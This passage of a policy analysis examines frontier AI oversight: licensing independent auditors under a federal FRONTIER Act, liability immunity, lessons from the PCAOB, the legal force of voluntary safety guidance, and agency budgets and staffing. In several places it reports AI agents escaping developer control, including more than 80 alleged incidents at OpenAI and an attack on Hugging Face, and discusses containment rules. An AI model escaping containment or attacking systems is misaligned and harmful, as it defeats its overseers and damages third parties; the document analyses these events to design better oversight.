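- how it would keep its methods up to date as models and companies change;
- any subcontractors it would use;
- the technical qualifications of its own staff and its subcontractors.

Besides judging the plan adequate, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant "has demonstrated its independence from the artificial intelligence industry". The bill doesn't define independence, and a strict definition would be impossible to meet. An IVO's clients would all be AI developers, so a firm that did no other work would earn all its income from the industry. A ban on former employees of developers would exclude many of the people who best understand these systems.

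The regulations must require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue, and to audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. They could usefully also bar an IVO from selling consulting to any developer it assesses, and bar its staff from holding shares in such a developer or negotiating for a job there. A limit on income from a single client would make sense later, but an IVO with only two clients could not meet a strict one.

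The bill lists six findings that would oblige the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

| Finding | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|
| The IVO's plan is materially misleading or inaccurate | |
| The IVO departs from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work | May discourage useful improvisation |
| A material change compromises its independence | Independence has no definition |
| Models it verified fail to reach an acceptable level of risk | The IVO may be punished for an honest misjudgement |
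| New technology makes its methods obsolete | Could happen every year |
| It fails to comply with its duties under the independent verification section | Read literally, covers one late report |

An IVO has a defence to the fourth finding if it identified the failure and recommended adequate corrective action that the developer didn't carry out. This rewards auditors for reporting problems, but also for recommending every safeguard they can think of, because a recommendation the developer didn't follow could later save the auditor's licence. A developer that received 200 recommendations could miss the three important ones.

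The bigger problem is that revocation is nearly the only sanction. The fines in the independent verification section apply only to developers, and the bill doesn't provide for suspending an IVO or limiting it to certain work. The regulations might add milder measures, but the six findings would still require revocation. If one of three IVOs lost its licence, its clients would have no auditor and no grace period to find another. Read literally, the bill could expose them to fines of up to $1 million a day because of the IVO's misconduct. An Under Secretary would therefore hesitate to revoke a licence, and IVOs would know that.

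Accounting has had this problem. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a criminal conviction over Enron (the Supreme Court later overturned it), leaving four large firms. In 2005, KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution while KPMG paid $456 million. A conviction could have reduced the four firms to three. An AI agency should have smaller penalties that it can use without putting an IVO out of business, including fines, bans on individual auditors and orders to redo an assessment at the IVO's expense.

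Subcontracting would make it easier to find enough expertise. An IVO could pass part of an assessment to a specialist, such as a biosecurity laboratory, while staying fully responsible for the report. The specialist would have to follow the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. A large firm could hold the licence and manage the work while several small research groups did the testing. The agency would need to watch for cases where a well-qualified subcontractor wins the licence but less experienced staff do most of the work.

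### Fines, lawsuits and immunity

In SB 1047, the California Legislature chose fines as the penalty for auditors. An auditor could not knowingly make a material misrepresentation in a report, and faced a civil penalty for breaching its duties intentionally or recklessly. The bill capped penalties at $100,000 for a repeated violation and $10 million in total for related ones. The penalty provisions were poorly drafted. The $50,000 cap on a first violation refers only to the section on computing clusters, so a court would have had to decide whether it applied to auditors. The clause that was probably meant to penalise misrepresentation cites the neighbouring paragraph, on publishing the report. SB 1047 did not require auditors to have a licence, so a dishonest auditor could have kept working after paying the fine.

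The federal bill also bans knowing misrepresentations by IVOs but sets no fine for them. The Under Secretary could revoke an offender's licence, and lying to the government is already a crime under general federal law. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused when a catastrophic risk materialised in a model it had assessed, except for federal lawsuits over death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct".

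The bill takes the term "wilful misconduct" from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. A plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew there was no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. Recklessness isn't enough, and the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence but can't demand documents until the IVO has had a chance to seek dismissal. An IVO that followed the act and the Under Secretary's rules cannot have committed wilful misconduct.

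Suppose an IVO hides a security flaw to keep a client, and a model then carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property without hurting anyone. The property's owners could not sue the IVO even if they could prove that it had lied, because the exception to its immunity covers only death and serious injury. The compliance auditor, which has a narrower job, has no immunity. It's also unclear whether a subcontractor would share the IVO's immunity, because the bill makes the subcontractor "stand in the place of" the IVO but grants immunity only to licensed organisations.

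Critics can reasonably object that immunity removes a reason to be careful. It also fits poorly with some of the statements supporting the bill. *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, quotes Andrew Freedman calling for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Freedman runs Fathom, which helped develop the IVO model. Under the July text, an IVO would be accountable through its licence but hardly ever to the people harmed.

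There is still a strong case for giving auditors some protection from liability. A catastrophe could cause billions of dollars in damage, far more than a small research group could pay, and insurers have no record of losses to set premiums from. Without protection, the most careful candidates might be the first to stay away. Liability beyond the amount that would bankrupt an auditor would also add little deterrence.

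Capping liability would be a better compromise than near-total immunity. Congress could limit an IVO's liability to, say, ten times its yearly fee for the assessment, require the IVO to carry insurance for that amount, and remove the cap for recklessness or fraud. On a $10 million fee, the IVO would risk up to $100 million for ordinary carelessness. If insurers refused to cover that amount, the government could insure the IVOs itself for the first few years.

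### The accounting oversight board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the closest working model for supervising private auditors. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. Until then, American accounting firms mostly reviewed one another. Firms that audit companies listed in the United States must now register with the PCAOB, which writes auditing standards, inspects firms' work, and can fine firms, bar individuals or revoke registrations. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms with listed clients at least every three years. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund the board, and accountants can hold only two of its five seats.

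Congress left the basic incentive in place, because companies still choose and pay their auditors. It gave the choice to a committee of outside directors, banned auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and required the lead partner to change every five years. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

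Research suggests that inspections by the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, improve audits. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom could not be inspected because foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors reacted more strongly to earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. These measures are all indirect, since nobody can observe the true quality of an audit.

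In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, inspectors concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, down from 46% in 2023. Those rates overstate the problem across the profession because inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits.

Two scandals are especially relevant to AI. KPMG hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review, which let its staff improve the paperwork before the inspections. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019. Plans to re-check AI auditors' work would also need to stay secret, in a much smaller field where everyone knows who is working on what. In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small firm whose deficient work had affected more than 1,500 filings. The firm was registered with the PCAOB throughout, but registration and inspection did not stop the deficient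 work.

The PCAOB has also become less secure. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the board survived. Its chair resigned that July at the SEC chairman's request, and in January 2026 the SEC appointed a new chair and three new members.

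Regular inspection is the most useful part for an AI agency to copy. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to oversee IVO licensing but doesn't require anyone to inspect IVOs on a schedule. Because there are so few IVOs, the agency could inspect each one every year and read the working papers behind every report. Its inspectors would need to understand frontier models about as well as the auditors do.

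### Who could do the work in 2026

Demand for AI auditors is growing faster than the profession. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* treats the audit requirement in Illinois's law as its main distinguishing feature. That requirement and the White House's December deadline both create work for auditors, and a federal law would add more.

Few organisations have examined frontier models closely. METR, which assessed Anthropic's research speed in November, is an obvious candidate on technical skill. It has avoided taking payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. That suggests more independence than most candidates can show, but developers can also influence evaluators who rely on voluntary access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication.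 An IVO licence would give such a group a legal right to records and direct contact with the government. Accepting fees from developers, however, would make METR less credible, which is another reason to pay auditors centrally.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is trying to build the AI auditing profession through work on standards and policy. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, with its four levels of assurance, is part of that effort. AVERI supported the FRONTIER Act in July but asked the sponsors to clarify some auditing provisions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

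The big accounting firms have the staff, insurance and experience of formal audits that research groups lack. But they would need to hire or subcontract most of the technical expertise, and their business ties to AI developers would create conflicts of interest. PwC agreed in 2024 to resell OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to about 470,000 employees. Security companies that test models for a fee have more relevant skills but often depend on the same developers for much of their income.

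Audit methods are as scarce as auditors. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan warns that the audits in OpenAI's blueprint rely on methods that don't yet exist. Supporters of licensed auditors partly agree. Fathom's Washington Examiner article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, acknowledges that a few independent laboratories are making progress but says the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs.

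Opponents can therefore argue that there are too few auditors for a mandatory scheme. The July bill's timing makes this problem worse, because all five developers would have to hire an auditor within a year even if the first licensed IVO could handle only one of them. The Under Secretary should be able to phase in the requirement as capacity grows, starting with the developers whose models pose the most risk.

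The shortage is less serious because the market is so small. If each developer needed a team of 15 specialists, five developers would need 75 people. A guaranteed fee and several years of predictable work would help attract them. Strict supervision, however, might drive some firms away. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the 2002 reforms. Those firms had tended to do poorer work, so their exit probably raised average quality. But AI auditing has perhaps a handful of firms, so it could not absorb losses as easily as accounting, which had hundreds to spare.

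### Keeping audits from becoming paperwork

Auditors may also fill in checklists without looking for danger, and parts of the federal bill encourage this. An IVO that follows the rules is safe from lawsuits, while one that departs from its approved plan risks its licence. A cautious IVO would run the approved tests, record the results and avoid awkward questions outside the plan. The licensing rules could reduce this risk by reserving part of every assessment for tests the auditor chooses, and by treating a documented change of method as compliance with the plan.

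The agency could also test the auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. For an AI audit, the agency could arrange with a few senior people at a developer to switch off an alarm in a sealed test system, or to leave a known weakness in a safeguard. An IVO that missed several planted faults would have to improve its methods or lose the work. The agency could pay a bonus for finding the faults, as Gujarat's scheme paid for accuracy, without first deciding how safe the developer's real models were.

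## Voluntary safety guidance and its legal effect

The agency's third main task is issuing safety guidance. Ignoring the guidance carries no penalty of its own, so developers will follow it only if they have another reason to.

### How advice can change conduct

A statute can require developers to consider the guidance, as SB 1047 would have done. A developer can comply with this duty and still reject a recommendation after considering it. But if engineers have to write down why the company is skipping a test, they may find it easier to run the test.

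Guidance can also become evidence in court. When someone sues over an accident, the court asks what a careful company would have done, and a public body's advice is an obvious source of evidence on that question. Common practice in the industry is evidence too, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court found them unseaworthy even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

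A safe harbour gives companies a stronger incentive to follow a named document, because it legally protects those that do. Since 2018 Ohio has given companies a defence against some data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as the one from NIST. However, a company can keep its protection by doing what the document lists, even after attackers have changed their methods.

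Buyers and insurers can set their own conditions. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's main purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation in procurement. This gives developers that want federal sales a commercial reason to take CAISI's methods seriously. Insurers could create a similar incentive through premiums. The Box Commons told CAISI in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that evaluation results increasingly inform underwriting, though that is one commenter's impression.

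Reputation is the weakest incentive for following voluntary guidance, and often the only one. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and independent audits. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### The guidance clause in SB 1047

California's agency would have issued its first guidance by 1 January 2027 and a new edition every year, each with the board's approval. The California Legislature wanted the guidance to include "more specific components of, or requirements under" developers' main safety duties. For example, where the bill required "reasonable" cybersecurity, the guidance could have listed particular controls. Despite the word "requirements", nobody would have had to follow the guidance.

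Like the audit rules, the guidance would have arrived late. The state could have sought penalties for violations from 1 January 2026, so developers would have had a duty to take reasonable care for a year without state advice on what that meant.

The bill also required the agency to consider outside opinion when it wrote thresholds and audit rules, but not when it wrote guidance. That omission could have exposed the guidance to legal challenge. California agencies generally can't apply a general standard that makes a statute more specific unless they have adopted it through the state's rulemaking procedure. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the California Supreme Court held a labour agency's written enforcement policy void for this reason. A developer could have argued that the yearly guidance was also an "underground regulation". The state would have replied that the bill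 authorised the guidance and that it bound nobody. That reply might have succeeded, but the bill did not include a sentence expressly exempting the guidance from the rulemaking procedure, which would have removed the doubt.

### A lawsuit over a skipped test

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and the first guidance recommended that outside testers spend 200 hours trying to bypass a new model's safeguards against cyberattacks. One developer decides that its own automated testing works better and releases its model in March 2027 without the outside test. In June, criminals bypass the safeguards and use the model to attack a power grid, causing $700 million in damage. This exceeds the bill's $500 million threshold for critical harm, and the Attorney General sues.

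The developer had to consider the guidance. A dated memo comparing the two methods would probably satisfy that duty. If nobody at the company opened the guidance, the developer broke the law, but a fine would still require a link between the violation and the harm (or an imminent threat to public safety). The developer would argue that it would have rejected the advice anyway.

The larger dispute would be over reasonable care. The bill gave courts four considerations that were "relevant but not conclusive" on that question. Guidance was not among them, so the state would have to introduce it through those four.

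| Consideration in the bill | How the state could use the skipped test | How the developer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the safety protocol | The protocol left out a test that an expert public body recommended | The protocol had a better test, with results to prove it |
| Whether the developer followed its protocol | The protocol promised to follow state guidance | The protocol promised only automated tests, and the developer ran them |
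| Comparison with developers of similarly powerful models | Competitors ran the 200 hours | Competitors skipped them too |
| Rigour in investigating and managing risk | Nobody recorded why the developer chose another method | A memo, test logs and a review by senior staff |

The second consideration perversely leaves a developer that never promises to follow the guidance at less legal risk than one that promises and falls short. The third gives guidance more legal weight as more companies adopt it. If four out of five developers run the outside test, the fifth has an inferior protocol on that point, but if none do, the recommendation loses much of its force.

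OpenAI has already made this kind of argument. California sued it on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). Under SB 1047, that reply might have helped OpenAI when a court compared it with other developers, but the court could still have found the whole industry careless, as in the tugboat case.

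Courts also tend to weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it could prevent. Suppose the outside test would have cost the developer $300,000 in fees and $5 million from a two-week delay. The test would have been worth its cost if it cut the chance of a $700 million loss by more than about 0.76 percentage points. The guidance could not establish the size of that reduction, but it would make it very hard for the developer to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

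The state would then have to show that the violation caused the harm. If the criminals used a trick that 200 hours of testing would probably have missed, the departure from the guidance matters much less.

A developer with a careful memo and good test data could well win this case, while one with neither would probably lose. Following the guidance would not have guaranteed a win, because the bill contained no safe harbour. A company that ran all 200 hours of the test, found a serious flaw and released the model anyway would be in a worse position than the one that skipped the test.

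The people who lost money could sue separately, because the bill left other law in place. In California, breaking a statute or regulation can create a presumption of negligence, but departing from guidance does not. These plaintiffs could therefore cite the skipped test only as evidence.

### Guidance that depends on another body's documents

The state's guidance, like the audit rules, had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. When the Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, the institute had just published the first draft of AI 800-1, its guidelines on preventing misuse of powerful models. A second draft followed in January 2025, with comments due by 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*.

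In June 2025, when the institute became CAISI, the Commerce Secretary told it to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry with voluntary standards. AI 800-1 seems to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* still listed it in December 2025 as awaiting the results of the consultation that closed in March, and no final version appears to have followed.

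California's agency would have been drafting its first guidance while this was happening. It would have had to decide whether CAISI's documents counted, since the bill named only the old institute and did not mention successors, and whether an unfinished draft was "guidance issued". A developer that disliked the state's recommendations could have challenged them on either point.

A new administration can also rewrite federal guidance. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for AI risk, according to a NIST (2026) presentation. Those subjects have little to do with catastrophic risk, but an administration could order changes to guidance on catastrophic risk in the same way. If NIST declared a safeguard unnecessary, California's agency could hardly recommend it and remain consistent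 with federal guidance.

A drafter can avoid most of this by citing a dated edition, providing for successors and letting the agency depart from a federal document if it publishes its reasons. Senator Warner's bill provides for successors by citing a NIST report on attacks against machine learning "or successor publication".

### CAISI's standards and Warner's best practices

CAISI's recent documents are mostly about measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft about testing language models. Others in the series cover the statistics of evaluations (AI 800-3) and monitoring after release (AI 800-4). These documents can help a developer test a model properly, but the developer also needs to know which safeguards are good enough. The stalled guidelines came closer to addressing that.

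As introduced, Obernolte's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would at least produce evidence on uptake, because it requires the AI centre to assess whether developers are adopting its standards and what stops them. The bill also requires the centre to consult AI developers before publishing any standard, but does not require it to consult independent researchers or the public.

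According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI both write voluntary guidelines and license auditors. An auditor that wanted to keep its licence would probably have judged its clients by those guidelines, which might have made them much less voluntary in practice.

The best practices that Warner's board would write also cover model cards (published technical descriptions of a model). The U.S. Senate text doesn't require developers to consider any of these practices, and it offers no protection for following them. Any pressure to follow them would come from reputation, customers and ordinary negligence law.

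The same bill has the NSA share "voluntary security guidance" with developers after testing their models. Oddly, the daily fine for releasing a model without giving the NSA access accrues for each day the model is available "without having obtained" this guidance. A developer would therefore have to obtain the guidance but would not have to follow it. A developer that had broken the access rule could hand over its model and still be fined while it waited for the guidance. If the NSA took six weeks to write it and the model stayed on the market, the developer could owe at least $4.2 million for that period alone.

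### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting binding duties under the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to companies, academics and civil society. It was finished on 10 July 2025, and on 1 August the European Commission formally recognised it as a way to comply with the act. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reports 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code restricts innovation, but must still comply with the act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

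The European Commission has promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, which makes supervision more predictable and reduces paperwork. Signing does not provide a safe harbour, because under the act only a formal European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. Signatories can still rely on the code to demonstrate that they comply. A company that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance to the Commission by other adequate means and faces some uncertainty, but it is not fined for refusing to sign.

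The code became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can now fine providers and order them to correct a problem or reduce a risk (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Signing the code has not spared companies from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and both received the AI Office's questions about escaped models this autumn.

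Signatories can also join a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to interpret the code. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most have joined. The taskforce gives companies quick answers, but it also lets a group made up of signatories influence how their regulator interprets the code.

### Whether developers follow voluntary commitments

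The number of signatures is a poor measure of compliance. Many of the 26 signatories are small firms that do not train models near the frontier, and no major Chinese developer signed.

The commitments that leading developers made to President Biden in 2023 are a better test, because researchers have checked them. Companies promised internal and external red-teaming (adversarial testing), among other things, and meant the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues (White House, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The best scored 83% and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have had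 good security that they didn't disclose, but outsiders couldn't tell, which is a serious weakness in a commitment that relies on reputation.

Evidence from other industries is more encouraging. The legal scholar Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people in and around American regulation for *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019). He found that companies felt strong pressure to follow guidance when they needed an agency's approval for their products or dealt with its inspectors constantly, and much less when the agency only occasionally took someone to court. These findings suggest that SB 1047's guidance would have put fairly weak pressure on developers, because they would not have needed approval to release a model. The yearly audit would have added some pressure.

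### Is guidance a rule in disguise?

If companies feel they have to follow guidance, an agency can regulate without the public comment and court review that apply to binding rules. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), a federal appeals court set aside guidance on monitoring air pollution because the Environmental Protection Agency was treating it as binding.

A stronger example is the voluntary scheme President Trump ordered in June 2026, in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners. The benchmarks that decide which models qualify are classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10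 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Hess (2026) had earlier listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The September accord, too, was soon followed by the White House's December deadline for hiring auditors.

An agency can add safeguards to guidance without turning it into a rule. NIST took public comments on both drafts of AI 800-1, and The AI Alliance, an industry and research group, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The FDA generally seeks comments on important guidance before using it, and its procedures let companies choose another approach that satisfies the law. An AI agency should have to seek comments in the same way, allow alternatives, and answer developers who ask whether their alternative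 is acceptable. These safeguards take weeks or months, but the delay is worthwhile for guidance that a court might later treat as evidence of reasonable care.

### Does guidance change anything?

Sceptics make the opposite complaint, that careful developers would have acted well anyway and careless ones will ignore advice. The scores on the 2023 commitments give this view some support, as does the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI, which alleges that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies. A developer that breaks its own rules may not pay much attention to a state agency's suggestions.

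But the lawsuit also shows how a voluntary statement can have legal effect. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models and test them in secure environments. It relies on laws against unfair competition and public nuisance that don't mention AI. A developer that publicly adopts an agency's guidance and then ignores it could face the same kind of claim.

The value of such a claim depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, and that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of its agents. Counting one violation per incident would give a total of about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted one violation per person deceived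 instead, and if a million users were misled, the total would be $5 billion.

The objection is right about companies that make no commitments. A court can judge them against the guidance after an accident, but the guidance does little to prevent the accident.

### What belongs in guidance and what needs a rule

Guidance suits matters where methods change quickly, where developers can reasonably differ, and where a company that gets it wrong mostly harms itself. A binding rule is better when a company can gain by cutting corners at other people's expense, especially if an inspector can easily check whether it has complied.

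| Matter | Better form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Rule | Companies need to know which duties they have |
| Deadlines for reporting incidents | Rule | Silence can benefit the developer, and dates are easy to check |
| Auditors' access and independence | Rule | The developer has an interest in limiting both |
| Tests for hacking or weapons ability | Guidance | Good methods go out of date within months |
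| Statistical methods for evaluations | Guidance | The right choice depends on the test |
| Containing AI agents during dangerous tests | Rule for the result, guidance for the method | Outsiders suffer if the agents escape, but techniques improve |

Containment illustrates how rules and guidance can work together. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face reported the attack, days later. A rule could require developers to keep such agents off the public internet and to detect an escape within hours. Guidance could describe suitable network controls and alarms, and the agency could revise it after each incident without amending the rule.

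A legislature can also require developers to explain any departure from the guidance without requiring them to follow it. Listed companies in Britain must either comply with a code on corporate governance or publish their reasons for departing from it. SB 53 partly adopts this approach by requiring large developers to describe how they use recognised standards. SB 1047's duty to "consider" guidance was weaker because it didn't require developers to write anything down. In the lawsuit over the skipped test, a duty to explain would have made the developer produce the memo before the attack, when the agency could still have objected to it.

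Published explanations would also show the agency which recommendations developers reject and why. If nearly every developer follows a recommendation for two or three years and the rest give poor reasons for refusing, the agency can propose it as a binding rule and take comments in the usual way.

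## Staff, money, secrets and speed

An AI agency needs staff who can tell when a developer or auditor has described a model incorrectly. They need computing power to run their own tests, secure storage for the results, and a budget that lasts long enough to make the job worth taking.

The paperwork would be modest. There would be at least ten adequacy reports a year. The House of Representatives text of the July FRONTIER Act also requires each of the five leading developers to summarise the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months, which adds 20 documents a year. The Under Secretary must also review every incident report a developer submits. A few dozen people could handle this work if they understood frontier models well.

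### Budgets and staff today

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | About $15 million | Probably a few dozen |
| AI centre in H.R. 9363 | Up to $20 million, 2027 to 2032 | A cap on specially hired experts |
| CAISI in the Great American AI Act draft | Up to $100 million, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No cap on specially hired experts |
| Under Secretary's office in the July FRONTIER Act | No authorised amount, and a fee for registration costs only | No special hiring power |
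| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80 million to $90 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office | Reportedly €46.5 million to start up in 2024 | More than 125 in 2025, across all its AI work |

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's annual funding at $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times that total and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of the British one. The two ratios imply similar British budgets.

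The UK institute has also produced more visible results with its funding than CAISI. DSIT, its parent department, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. According to Transformer, the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws privately, but it has had plenty of opportunity to find them. The CHRO Association lists CAISI testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

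The American bills authorise spending only up to a set limit, and a separate appropriations law has to provide the money. Roll Call reports that Representative Obernolte called the $20 million in H.R. 9363 "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House rule that stops bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The White House has asked for $27 million for 2027.

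The Institute for Progress estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its present work and $84 million to do that work in full. The larger budget would pay for about 185 people, at an assumed $350,000 each, and less than $6 million of computing. It does not cover writing binding rules or licensing auditors. The $100 million in the Great American AI Act draft would have had to pay for those too, so it looks reasonable rather than generous. The institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it matched Britain's share of government spending. That comparison is less useful, because testing a model costs about the same in a large country as in a small one.

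Secure computing could cost much more. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with its own high-security computing facilities, at $67 million to $155 million a year plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. Setup alone could take between half and nine-tenths of the $300 million that the draft act provides over three years. Sharing existing facilities would be cheaper, but the agency would depend on its hosts for access. Warner's bill has developers hand a model's weights to the National Security Agency, which already runs secure computers, and the Energy Department's laboratories have supercomputers and nuclear expertise. Access to AI models is already uneven within the government. The agency that defends critical infrastructure still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release.

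### CAISI's lost leaders

CAISI has had trouble keeping leaders as well as paying for staff. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety and a former OpenAI researcher, left at about the same time.

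In October the administration planned to move three more senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. CAISI still had no permanent director in early November. It had also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and Transformer reported that the administration had ordered this. Some observers told ABC News that working closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The moves could also leave fewer experienced people to do the testing.

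Burns's removal is a bad sign for recruitment. Most people qualified to run such an office have worked for a frontier developer. If an administration rejects those who worked for a company it dislikes, the few remaining candidates will mostly come from companies it favours.

### Pay and hiring

The Institute for Progress bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington in 2025. Frontier developers commonly pay experienced researchers several times that, much of it in shares. The House's draft Great American AI Act would have let the Secretary of Commerce hire scientists and engineers outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the Vice President's official rate, about $290,000. It would also have removed the limit of 15 people that NIST can hire under a similar power. Obernolte also tried to lift that limit through an amendment to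 H.R. 9363, but withdrew that amendment as well.

A higher salary would narrow the gap but not close it. The AI Security Institute has still recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some people will accept less money for public work. They probably expect early access to models and some influence over what happens next. CAISI offers less of both when it can't publish its findings and when, as Transformer reports, senior officials make the main decisions about new models without it. The draft act's three-year expiry date would also have deterred researchers, who would be leaving well-paid jobs for an office that might close.

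### Fees or appropriations

The two federal texts treat fees very differently. The draft Great American AI Act let CAISI charge large developers and licensed auditors for the full cost of its work and spend the money without waiting for Congress. The July FRONTIER Act charges large developers only for the cost of registering them, which involves collecting details of their owners, addresses and contacts. Those fees might cover the salaries of a couple of clerks. The rest of the office would depend on appropriations that the bill does not authorise, or on money moved from elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

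The industry could easily afford full fees. If five developers split $100 million equally, each would pay $20 million, which is 0.04% of yearly revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. A developer just above the $5 billion threshold averages about $1.7 billion a year and would pay 1.2% of that. Charging in proportion to revenue or AI spending would be fairer.

Fees also protect an agency from budget disputes. When much of the federal government shut down for 43 days in late 2025, the Patent and Trademark Office, also part of the Commerce Department, stayed open on fees it had saved. But if an agency has only five payers, one merger or bankruptcy could remove a fifth of its income.

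Critics of fees usually object that the regulator comes to treat the companies as customers. Fees supply nearly half of the Food and Drug Administration's budget, and every five years the agency negotiates its performance goals for reviewing drugs with the companies that pay. Faster reviews have helped patients as well as companies, but an AI agency should not have to bargain over its income with the developers it regulates. Setting the fees by a formula in the statute would avoid that.

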